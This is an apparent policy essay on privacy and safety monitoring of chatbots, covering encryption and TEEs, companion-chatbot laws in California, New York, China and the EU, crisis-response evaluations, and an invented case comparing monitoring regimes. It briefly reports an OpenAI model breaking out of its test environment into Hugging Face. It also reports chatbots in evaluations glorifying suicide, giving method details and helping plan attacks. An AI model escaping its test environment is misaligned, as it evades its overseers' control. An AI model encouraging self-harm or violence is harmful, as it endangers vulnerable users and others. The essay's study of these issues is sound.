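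The main drawback of running a chatbot on the user's own device is lower quality, because the model has to be small enough to fit. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4 GB, which fits on a good phone or laptop. A model with a trillion parameters, stored the same way, takes up about 500 GB. The smaller, more private model may therefore give someone in distress worse answers and be worse at recognizing a crisis.

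A local model also doesn't protect users from the people around them, whom many users fear most. If the program saves its chats, a jealous husband who knows the laptop's password can read them. A friend found Sophie Rottenberg's ChatGPT conversations on Rottenberg's laptop without OpenAI's help.

### Computing on encrypted text

In principle, a server could answer a message without ever decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. In one early scheme, by Pascal Paillier, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

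E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b)

Raising E(a) to the power w gives the encryption of w × a. A server can therefore compute a weighted sum, the most common operation in a language model, without knowing a or b. But a model also needs other operations, and newer schemes that allow them are slow because they have to approximate these operations with many additions and multiplications. Each multiplication also adds noise that the computer must periodically reduce.

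Apple already uses homomorphic encryption for small jobs, such as looking up an unknown caller's number. Language models are much harder to run this way. In 2024 a system called THOR, by Jungho Moon and colleagues, took ten minutes on one graphics chip to process about 100 words with BERT-base, a small model from 2018 that doesn't write replies. Biderman and colleagues say such privacy techniques are several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing, unless they reduce quality instead. At a thousand times slower, a five-second reply would take about 83 minutes. *AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, also describes homomorphic encryption as far from practical for AI models and discusses TEEs as the alternative.

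Faster homomorphic encryption would make monitoring even harder. A company could run a suicide classifier on the encrypted text, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the user's device could decrypt it.

### OpenAI's plan and its test with businesses

In November 2025, during its dispute with The New York Times over chat logs, OpenAI said its long-term plans included client-side encryption for ChatGPT. This encrypts messages on the user's device but, unlike client-side scanning, does not check them for forbidden content. OpenAI said such features would help keep conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". It also planned fully automated safety checks, and said only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers.

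These promises conflict unless the encryption has an exception. A reviewer can read a flagged threat only if some program can release it from the encrypted conversation. OpenAI could run that program in a TEE and let outsiders verify that it releases only what OpenAI has announced. Users would then have strong protection against curious employees, but the program could still release anything its instructions allowed. "Threats to someone's life" might include suicide, so users couldn't know what they were accepting until OpenAI defined the phrase.

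A year later, on 25 November 2026, Sam Altman announced an OpenAI test of "private inference" with a small group of business customers, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Private inference isolates customers' data while the model is running, and OpenAI offers it alongside Private Safety Processing. It is an early version, and OpenAI had not announced a price. Anthropic published a design for similar technology with the security company Pattern Labs in 2025. Marlinspike says that Claude and ChatGPT "are not operating private services", though he thinks the big companies could build one.

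### Watching the models instead of the users

Marlinspike objects to safety monitoring as well as to data collection. According to Constantin, he complained in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that AI companies rate users' activity for "badness" and have people read whatever scores highest. He called the result a "machinery of mass surveillance", larger and more efficient than any before it. *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)*, from Conversations with Tyler, lists the related view that law enforcement should deliberately be kept imperfect.

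Marlinspike would rather watch the models. AI companies would train narrow models, each able to recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general-purpose ones. Cowen mentioned an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts. Marlinspike said it does.

His warning about the machinery is well founded, since a company can easily turn it to other purposes. His alternative also directly addresses harm that a chatbot causes. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a teenager who allegedly died of an overdose after ChatGPT gave him a wrong answer about taking two drugs together. A narrow model could test for such answers before release, using invented conversations. But some failures appear only in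 long conversations with real people, and the narrow model would have to read what those users wrote to find them.

But a model can behave well while its user remains dangerous. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly refused Jesse Van Rootselaar's requests. If so, a program that monitored only the model's conduct might have found little wrong, because the warning sign was what she wrote. If she had written it to Confer, no employee could have read it and argued for calling the police. Nobody would have seen the Brazilian farmer's messages about his son either, and nobody would know to help a user who was about to die and had told only the chatbot.

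Christakis and Swire reply that police have more information than ever from other sources, such as location records and cloud backups. This is a good answer when police already have a suspect, but a weaker one when nobody suspects the user, which is when a chatbot company's report adds most.

The number of reports to the police that would be lost depends on the size of the service. At OpenAI's recent referral rate, a service with a million users would lose about one a year if its operator could not read the conversations, and ChatGPT would lose about 800. A small private service may still attract more than its share of dangerous people. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT she would switch to another company's AI, and someone planning violence has a good reason to choose a service where nobody else can read the conversations.

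Much less protection is lost when the risk is suicide, because OpenAI doesn't report adults at risk of self-harm to the police anyway. Privacy may also help some of these adults. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* argues that people who don't feel safe asking an AI about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. Someone who has stopped mentioning suicide to ChatGPT might mention it to a chatbot whose operator can't read the conversation, and get a crisis number.

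### What protection remains

The model can still refuse a dangerous request or respond to a crisis, since it has to read the message to answer it. How well it does this depends on the model. Confer's free version uses a somewhat limited model, which may decline questions that would be censored in China. People who run models on their own computers can choose one that rarely refuses requests.

A separate classifier can also check the conversation inside the TEE. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests preventing misuse this way, by checking every use of a model without collecting chats. According to Christakis and Swire, Meta already runs such classifiers in its TEE. They can block a reply the model would have given, and the system temporarily blocks users who keep trying to get around its safeguards, all without showing anyone at Meta what the user wrote.

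Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that Incognito Chat will steer users towards helpful information if it can, then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting" with them, Good Morning America reported. This is sensible when someone keeps asking how to make a bomb, but it would be a bad way to treat a suicidal person, who may have chosen this chatbot because no human would read the conversation. Christakis and Swire write that models generally direct such users to support instead of refusing outright, but neither outsiders nor Meta can see how often this works in Incognito Chat.

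Meta can learn of a bad answer if the user reports it, which sends Meta that part of the conversation, but a user who has died can't file a report. PakBiz's *WhatsApp Launches Private 'Incognito' Mode for AI Chats* reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey University, warned that because Incognito chats disappear, there may be no evidence after a case of self-harm. Adam Raine's parents learned what ChatGPT had told him by searching his devices, but they would have found nothing if he had used an Incognito chat.

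Christakis and Swire point out that being unable to read conversations also protects the company, because many lawsuits depend on what it knew. They want accountability to depend instead on how the refusals and classifiers are designed. For this to work, outsiders would need to test Meta's exact model and classifiers with invented conversations, including long ones about suicide, and publish the results.

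An alert that the user has agreed to could restore some contact with other people. The user would save a friend's number on her phone. If the classifier in the TEE detected a serious risk of suicide, it would mark the encrypted reply, and her phone would send the friend a short message she had approved in advance, while the company would learn nothing. No reviewer could remove false alarms, so the app should give her a few minutes to cancel the message, although this would also let her stop a correct alert. Neither Confer nor Meta appears to offer this. OpenAI launched Trusted Contact a week before Meta announced Incognito Chat, as Dawan Africa noted, but it relies on reviewers who can read the conversation.

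Someone planning to kill another person would not sign up for such an alert. To warn the victim, the code in the TEE would have to release a message without the user's agreement. This is technically possible, and if the code were public, attestation would let users confirm when it could happen. But users planning violence could read the same code and move to a service that doesn't do this, or to a model on their own laptop.

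## Laws on companion chatbots in California, New York and China

A chatbot whose operator can't read the conversations can still comply with the companion chatbot laws of California and New York. Both states require a response to users who express suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot can give that response itself. China's rules also require the company to contact someone the user knows, so the company has to link what the user wrote to the user's real identity.

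### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as mental health. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, but Singer and Sheehan find some ambiguity in how the California and New York laws treat general-purpose chatbots (*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, 2026).

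California requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include, at minimum, a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or text service. Companies must also publish details of the protocol on their websites. The law doesn't require them to have an employee read the conversation, or to alert relatives or the police.

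When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing them sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties depend on what the company knows, it can avoid them by not asking about age. But a duty to find out users' ages would mean checking identity documents or analysing what everyone writes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has opposed a federal bill on age checks for chatbots for similar reasons. Common Sense Media withdrew its support for SB 243 after late amendments that it thought weakened the bill.

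From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office will publish the data.

The number of referrals will be a poor measure of how many suicidal users a chatbot misses. Suppose two apps each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year, and each user should get one referral. If one app refers 9,000 of them and the other only 500, the worse app will look as if it has fewer users in trouble. An earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed in 2025, would have required regular independent audits with public summaries. It would also have made companies count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot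 itself brought up suicide. Lawmakers could have kept these requirements without identifying anyone in the reports.

Users injured by a company's violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A user who sues will probably need the chats as evidence, and the company may need them for its defence. This gives companies a reason to keep intimate conversations, and the law sets no limit on how long they can keep them.

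Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, has proposed a new bill, SB 300, that would amend the section containing the crisis protocol and the rules for minors. An Assembly committee approved the bill by 12 votes to one on 1 July 2026 and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*.

### New York's duty to detect

New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025. Its main rule, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires anyone who provides an AI companion to have a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the software detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 line.

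California's law implicitly requires chatbots to detect suicidal users, because they must refer those users to help. New York's law expressly requires "reasonable efforts" at detection. That wording sensibly allows for errors, since no classifier catches everyone, but companies don't have to report figures that would help outsiders judge their efforts.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Over a year that comes to about $5.5 million, which could ruin a small companion app but would matter little to OpenAI. A separate bill that reached its third reading in the State Senate would ban companion features that the state considers unsafe for minors.

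### China's final rules

Five government bodies issued China's final rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They are mandatory, although their title includes the word "interim". They apply to services that simulate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to tools for work, study or customer service that don't offer such interaction.

The draft was stricter in requiring a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm (Article 11 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

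Staffing would also have been difficult. If an app had 10 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, employees would have to replace the chatbot in 15,000 conversations a week. At half an hour each, this would occupy about 190 people full time.

China's final rules replaced the takeover requirement with what AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes as a softer duty to intervene. Under Article 13, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, a company that discovers a user is experiencing extreme emotions must have the chatbot comfort them and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the company must provide assistance and promptly contact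 the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Asking for a clearer sign before telling anyone else is sensible. But Article 13 also requires the company to contact someone if a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. If a woman tells her companion chatbot that she has lost her savings to a fraudster, the company may call her husband. OpenAI's Trusted Contact warns the user first, but the rules don't require the company to do so. The company may call an emergency contact instead of a guardian, but it doesn't have to, even when the user fears the guardian.

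Article 12 of the final rules makes companies ask users in general for a guardian or emergency contact, whereas the draft required only minors and elderly users to name one when they registered. But regulators removed a requirement to notify the authorities about users who posed a major safety risk. The corresponding article now concerns risks in the service itself. The police may still obtain chats under other laws.

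In China, companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must take effective steps to identify minors, whereas California's duties towards minors depend on whether the company already knows a user is a minor. They must also watch for signs that any user is becoming dependent, and remind all users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. To recognise dependence, software has to analyse how someone uses the companion over time, even if the person never mentions a crisis.

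Some of China's privacy rules are stronger than OpenAI's. Users must be able to copy and delete their chats, and companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in those chats, whereas OpenAI only lets users opt out. The draft required consent to train on any chat data. Singer and Sheehan correctly expected regulators to soften this, because almost all Chinese AI companies train on users' conversations.

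A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if no other law sets the penalty. If the violation harmed someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), according to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The company can also be ordered to stop the service, which is a much greater threat than the fines.

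### Companions that disappeared in July

Some companies withdrew their companions instead. Tencent removed a feature for custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June. ByteDance and Alibaba then announced that they would switch off similar features in Doubao and Qwen by 15 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to view their data, while Alibaba told Qwen users they would lose access to their earlier conversations. Users protested about the lost chat histories.

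Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes emotional dependency as the main concern behind the regulations. Yet losing the companion may also harm a user who is already dependent. In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults used role-play companions for a week and then stopped for a week. Participants who began with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety felt some relief while using the companions. After they stopped, their emotions fluctuated more, and some became more depressed. The study doesn't prove that stopping caused this, and it excluded people with serious mental health conditions. Still, regulators should make companies announce a closure well in advance and let users download their conversations.

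### Responding in the chat or telling somebody

The table compares the duties that matter most for monitoring.

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company detect? | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same | These, and also extreme emotions, dependence and major financial loss |
| What must the chatbot do? | Refer the user to a crisis service | The same | Comfort the user and encourage them to seek help |
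| Whom must the company contact? | Nobody | Nobody | A guardian or emergency contact |
| What must it keep? | No rule on chats | No rule on chats | Network logs, as other laws require |
| What must it report? | Its protocols and a yearly count of referrals | Nothing | Safety assessments, if it is large or launches a new service |
| Who enforces the law? | Injured users | The attorney general | Government regulators |

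A chatbot can refer a user to crisis services without anyone else seeing the referral. A service like Confer could show the referral from inside its trusted execution environment and release only the total number of referrals for California's yearly report.

Contacting a relative can't stay private in this way, because the company needs to link the conversation to a name and phone number, and the relative learns something about the user. The Chinese rules don't expressly require an employee to read the chat first, so software could send the message automatically. But at the 12.5% precision in the earlier example for ChatGPT, seven out of eight messages would be false alarms. Limiting alerts to clear statements would reduce the errors but not eliminate them. In practice, a company that wants to contact the right families needs someone to read the flagged conversations.

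### Mental health inferences under EU law

The EU has no law specifically on companion chatbots, but the General Data Protection Regulation's special protection for health data, which complicated Facebook's search for suicidal posts, limits how chatbot companies may look for suicide risk. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer's orders from an online pharmacy are health data even if the medicines are only probably for that customer. By the same reasoning, a score that gives a user a 60% chance of being suicidal is probably health data, even if the user is well.

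The company therefore needs one of the regulation's special justifications. The exception for saving a life is as hard to use here as it was for Facebook. Explicit consent would suit a companion app better, because the company could ask for it when the user opens an account, though accepting general terms of service would not be enough. EU or national legislators could also authorise detection for an important public interest, provided the law was proportionate and protected users' rights.

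The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone, and more tightly if they rely on health data. Automatically messaging a mother that her son may be suicidal could well fall under these restrictions, which would give a company another reason to have a person review the chat before alerting anybody. Showing the son a crisis number probably affects him too little for the restrictions to apply.

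In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had, among other faults, processed users' data without a valid legal basis and failed to check their ages.

### How companion apps respond to suicidal users

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRROR-Eval, a test of how chatbots respond in a crisis. The researchers, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six invented people, from a teenager to an elderly widow. Each person had suicidal thoughts in one version and an explicit plan in another. The researchers ran ten 20-turn conversations for each version with each of eight chatbots, 960 in total.

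Another model, GPT-5.4, then marked harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide, describing methods or discouraging professional help. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five such marks.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
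| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps became more dangerous when the user had a plan. In 170 of their 240 conversations at that stage, they glorified or normalised suicide, encouraged the user to act, or gave information about methods. GPT-5.5 became safer at that stage, and its rate fell from 23.3% to 10%. Even the two safest chatbots gave at least one harmful reply in nearly half of their conversations.

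Grok responded with appropriate seriousness in 85% of its conversations by the test's measure, yet its rate of repeated harm was about the same as the companion apps'. Better detection of danger alone would therefore not have fixed its replies.

California and New York already required crisis referrals when Liao and colleagues collected the conversations, between May and July 2026, though the researchers write that no mandatory safety standards exist specifically for companion chatbots. The companion apps scored 5.4% on the test's measure of such referrals, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. If the apps treat real users in those states the same way, they are very probably breaking both laws.

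The test can't establish that they are. The invented users were Singaporean and sometimes wrote in Singlish, and an app may show Americans different notices. Six experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour, but not whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly to the transcripts. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.4 may have judged GPT-5.5 too favourably. However, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap between 5.4% and 82.9%. Regulators could easily repeat the test from an address in Los Angeles or New York.

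An app could also refer users to a crisis line every time and still be dangerous. If Replika showed the 988 number and then encouraged a user's suicide plan, California's yearly count would include the referral but not the encouragement. SB 243 does require a protocol against harmful content, but a regulator would need to read the replies to know whether it worked.

California and New York do not require crisis protocols to cover eating disorders or violence towards others, though conversations about both can be dangerous. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with nine simulated users who had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, or belonged to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with eating disorders discussed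 ways to compensate for eating, and 31.2% when an incel user described violent fantasies.

Deng and colleagues found that risky conversations began less predictably and varied more in length among vulnerable users, and they recommend safeguards that adapt to each person over time. Such safeguards might catch dangers that aren't apparent in any single message, but they require software to keep track of an intimate relationship. California could restore the independent audits it dropped from SB 243 and have the auditors test chatbots in simulated conversations with invented users. The auditors could then find dangerous replies without reading real people's conversations.

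## Five monitoring regimes applied to one conversation

Invented conversations can test both chatbots and monitoring rules. The conversation below is deliberately ambiguous, because most rules lead to the same decision in clear cases.

### Martin, Keith and the gun

This example is invented. Martin is 44 and lives alone in an American town. For seven months he has talked most nights to a companion chatbot called Wren. At 11:50 one Tuesday night he tells it that he hasn't slept properly for weeks and can't see the point of carrying on. He blames Keith Dolan, his former business partner, who he says cheated him out of the garage they ran together. At 12:20 he mentions that he bought a handgun on Saturday. Wren asks what it is for. Martin writes, "Don't know yet. Keith should find out what this feels like," and logs off.

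In the harmless ending, Martin bought the gun to go target shooting with his brother. He feels slightly better for having complained, and the next week he sees a lawyer about the garage. In the harmful ending, he drives to Keith's house on Friday and shoots him and then himself.

Martin's words are the same in both. He names a person and a weapon but gives no plan or date. His phrase "what this feels like" could refer to losing a business or to wanting to die. The table assumes that any monitoring software flags the conversation.

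| Regime | Who reads it | Harmless ending | Harmful ending | What Martin knew beforehand | Who can check the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | Only the chatbot | Nothing happens | Nobody learns of the danger | That nobody else would read it | Outsiders, if the company publishes its code |
| Response in the chat only | The chatbot and a classifier | He sees a crisis number he doesn't need | He may call it or ignore it, and Keith gets no warning | That the chatbot may suggest help | Researchers, using invented users |
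| Alert to a chosen contact | Software, and possibly a reviewer | His sister makes a needless call | She may reach him in time, but Keith gets no warning | Whom the company would alert, and why | His sister, but only for her own alert |
| Human review with discretionary referral | Software, reviewers and perhaps the police | A reviewer dismisses the flag, or the police visit him | The police may hear of it before Friday | That the company "may" tell the police | Almost nobody, unless it publishes figures |
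| Legal duty to report | Software, usually reviewers, and the police or a public agency | The police or the agency probably look into him | They probably hear of it before Friday | What the law says, if he has heard of it | A regulator or a court |

Without monitoring, which is roughly what Confer offers, Wren may answer Martin well or badly, but nobody else will know which.

A good answer would deal with the gun. Wren could ask Martin whether he is thinking of killing himself or Keith, and suggest that his brother keep the gun for a few weeks. This might protect both men without anyone else reading the chat, and in the harmless ending it would inconvenience Martin very little. But many chatbots have handled violence badly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten of them in late 2025, posing as 13-year-old boys who were planning attacks. Eight were willing to help, and only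 Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Companies have since replaced most of those models, so the result is stronger evidence that chatbots need testing than of how today's chatbots behave.

Legal pressure could also make the answers worse. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that companies afraid of lawsuits will push crisis numbers at everyone or cut conversations off. A bill that a California Assembly committee analysed comes close to requiring the cutoff. If a user twice expressed an intent to harm themselves or others within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Martin's remark about Keith could count as the second time. If the company had no moderator on duty at 12:20, the chatbot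 would stop replying to Martin while he was talking to no one else and there was a gun in the house.

Martin has named his sister Ruth as his contact. With an alert modeled on OpenAI's Trusted Contact, she would learn that he had discussed suicide but not that he had a gun. That keeps more of the conversation private, but Ruth might drive to his house without knowing he is armed. The company could ask users at sign-up whether an alert may mention a weapon. It also needs a rule for cases in which the user threatens his own contact, because the alert would otherwise send Ruth to check on Martin even if his grudge were against her.

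A reviewer could look back over seven months of chats. Plans for the shooting range would be a reason to dismiss the flag, while a question about when Keith gets home would be a reason to report Martin. Under the criteria OpenAI adopted after Tumbler Ridge, a reviewer could refer Martin even though he gave no date. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, Yahoo's chief information security officer, Sean Zadig, describes looking beyond the messages to research where users live, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to act. This research makes the decision more accurate, but it extends the monitoring to Martin's life outside the chat.

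### Necessity and proportionality

Human rights law allows a government to intrude on privacy only if it can justify doing so. Courts word the test differently, but it usually comes down to four questions:

- Is the aim important enough?
- Does the measure help to achieve it?
- Could something less intrusive achieve it about as well? This is the question of necessity.
- Is the benefit worth the harm to everyone affected? This is the question of proportionality.

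Canada's Department of Justice applied a version of this test to Bill C-34, the country's proposed online safety law, in a statement tabled in October 2026. The department explained that a law is overbroad if it captures some conduct that has nothing to do with its purpose, and that a lawful search must intrude on privacy "no more than reasonably necessary". These rules bind governments, not companies, so they would apply directly to a law that required Wren's maker to report Martin. If the company reported him by choice, the rules would only be a standard for judging its decision, though a fair one.

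Saving a life is clearly important enough, so the difficult questions are the last two. Suppose 1,000 users write something as alarming as Martin did, and five of them would otherwise attack the person they name. Suppose also that a report to the police has a 24% chance of stopping an attack, as in the earlier Tumbler Ridge illustration. If the company reports all 1,000 users, the police prevent about 1.2 attacks. If reviewers screen the conversations first and report four of the five dangerous users and 20% of the others, the police get 203 reports and prevent about one attack.

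Screening would spare almost 800 harmless people an encounter with the police, but in about one of every 4,000 such conversations it would let through an attack that reporting everyone would have stopped. Whether that is "about as well" is a moral judgement, and people will answer differently depending on whether they think mostly of Keith or of the 800.

Reporting Martin to the police for suicide risk alone would usually fail the test of necessity, because a question from Wren, a crisis line or a call from Ruth could each protect him with much less intrusion than a police visit. The exception is if an attempt had begun and nobody else could reach him. None of these less intrusive steps reliably protects Keith, who doesn't know about the conversation, so a referral may be necessary for his sake.

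Martin's conversation suggests a danger to both Keith and himself. A company that never reports self-harm should still be able to report the threat to Keith, and when it does, it should tell the police that Martin may also be suicidal. They could then send somebody trained to respond to suicidal people, and would be less likely to treat him only as a gunman.

Proportionality also depends on how monitoring affects people whose chats the software checks without finding anything. Some of them will say less to Wren if they think a stranger might read it. This is a strong objection to human review and a duty to report, but a much weaker one to a crisis number that only the user sees.

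The answer changes again if Martin is 15. He could not legally have bought the gun from a shop, so it probably belongs to a parent, who can lock it away that night, whereas Ruth can only ask her adult brother to give his up. A parental alert would therefore do more good than an alert about an adult, and a teenager has less claim to decide alone. The CHAT Act, a bill that Senator Jon Husted introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require companies to notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. It would also require strict age checks, which would affect adults too. Consumer Choice Center's *The CHAT Act* objects that the bill defines companion chatbots too broadly and would create a "privacy and compliance nightmare". As with OpenAI's parental alerts, there should be an exception for unsafe homes, for example if the boy's grudge were against a violent stepfather.

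### Proposals for a duty to report

Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, published in the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology in March 2026, proposes a legal duty to report, modeled on American law on child abuse images. Companies would have to send a tipline any content that their software flags as a serious threat. The tipline would consult experts, who would decide whether to tell the police. This adds a check between the company and the police. In the harmless ending, the experts might close Martin's case without anyone visiting him.

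The proposal's main problem is volume. In the earlier example, a classifier that wrongly flagged one ChatGPT user in 1,000 would raise about 900,000 false alarms a week. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 3,750 full-time experts for that one service. Companies could have their own staff screen the flags first, but then those staff would again make many of the decisions Van Dort wants to give to experts. She also concedes that a law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it isn't clear that harm is imminent. It isn't clear in Martin's case either.

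She cites Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent. It requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The threat to Keith might qualify, but Martin's risk of suicide would not, because suicide isn't a crime. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

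Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve crime. He told the New York Times that the police should decide which threats are credible. He also said OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might reflect poorly on its product. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report, because if Wren had spent weeks encouraging Martin's anger at Keith, its maker would have a reason to withhold the chats.

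Zadig thinks a duty would make things worse, because it could raise the same constitutional problem as compulsory searches for child abuse images. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns in the same article that more reports could overwhelm the police.

Another critic of the comparison with banks, Diab, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that companies would have to interpret language and predict behaviour while knowing almost nothing about the user's life. He adds that an independent agency would not solve this, because it would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and would still see only fragments. He is right about the scanning, but an agency with access to police records could supply some of the missing context, such as whether officers had been called to Martin's home before. It would also hold a large collection of intimate conversations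 linked to those records, which may be a worse problem than the missing context.

Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, also wants enforceable reporting obligations. She argues that companies will lean towards doing nothing as long as they set their own thresholds and face no consequences for mistakes. She notes that health professionals have reporting duties, though these vary from place to place. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could pass a reporting law but calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

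Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, would let the courts develop a narrow duty to protect. A company could meet it by restricting the account, telling the authorities or alerting an emergency contact, which she suggests even adults may need to name. This combines an alert to a chosen contact with a duty to report. She discusses a lawsuit in which Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it.

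Lior thinks a duty would be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists because users have weaker privacy protection online. That is a poor reason, because Martin confided in Wren much as he might have in a therapist, and the law's failure to protect him so far doesn't make his confidences less private. If courts developed the duty, they would also define it largely after disasters, and jurors would judge Wren's maker already knowing what happened on Friday.

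### Proposals for limits

Several authors would leave the decision about Martin with the company but make it easier for outsiders to check. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, wants companies to publish the standards they use to escalate a case and how many disclosures they make to the police each year. He opposes lowering the threshold for reports. Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies, the police and health professionals work out together. Both proposals amount to human review with discretionary referral.

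According to the Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911*, New York University's Center on Tech Policy proposes a legal obligation for companies to maintain, publish and follow a policy on violence. Human reviewers would assess credible, specific and imminent threats and refer them. Companies would have discretion over less clear cases and no general duty to monitor. Martin names his target but gives no date, so his case would probably be discretionary. The proposal is a reasonable compromise because a court or regulator could establish whether Wren's maker had followed its own rules without deciding whether Martin was dangerous.

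Civil liberties groups have proposed limits that could apply to more than one regime. OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that companies should assess whether their safety measures' effects on privacy and expression are proportionate. Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, explains that the regulator would have to do the same and give written reasons. Under this proposal, Wren's maker would have to explain why it needed human review when an alert to Ruth might have been enough. In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants the police to get a warrant before obtaining chat logs. That would stop the police from demanding the rest of Martin's seven months of chats without a warrant, but it would not stop Wren's maker from volunteering what he wrote on Tuesday.

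Clinicians focus more on what happens in the chat. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the Jed Foundation, an American suicide prevention group for young people, asks for tools that help a user make a safety plan during the conversation, buttons for contacting parents, counsellors or a crisis line, and a follow-up message 24 to 72 hours later. This combines a response in the chat with a contact the user chooses, although the foundation also wants high-risk messages to lead to "real help". If the same tools existed for adults, Martin could get a message on Thursday, the day before the harmful ending. Wren's maker would have to keep a record for two days that he was in trouble, but it would not have to keep what he wrote. That fits the American Medical Association's request, reported by Medical Economics, for limits on retaining sensitive conversations and clear consent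 for the use of data.

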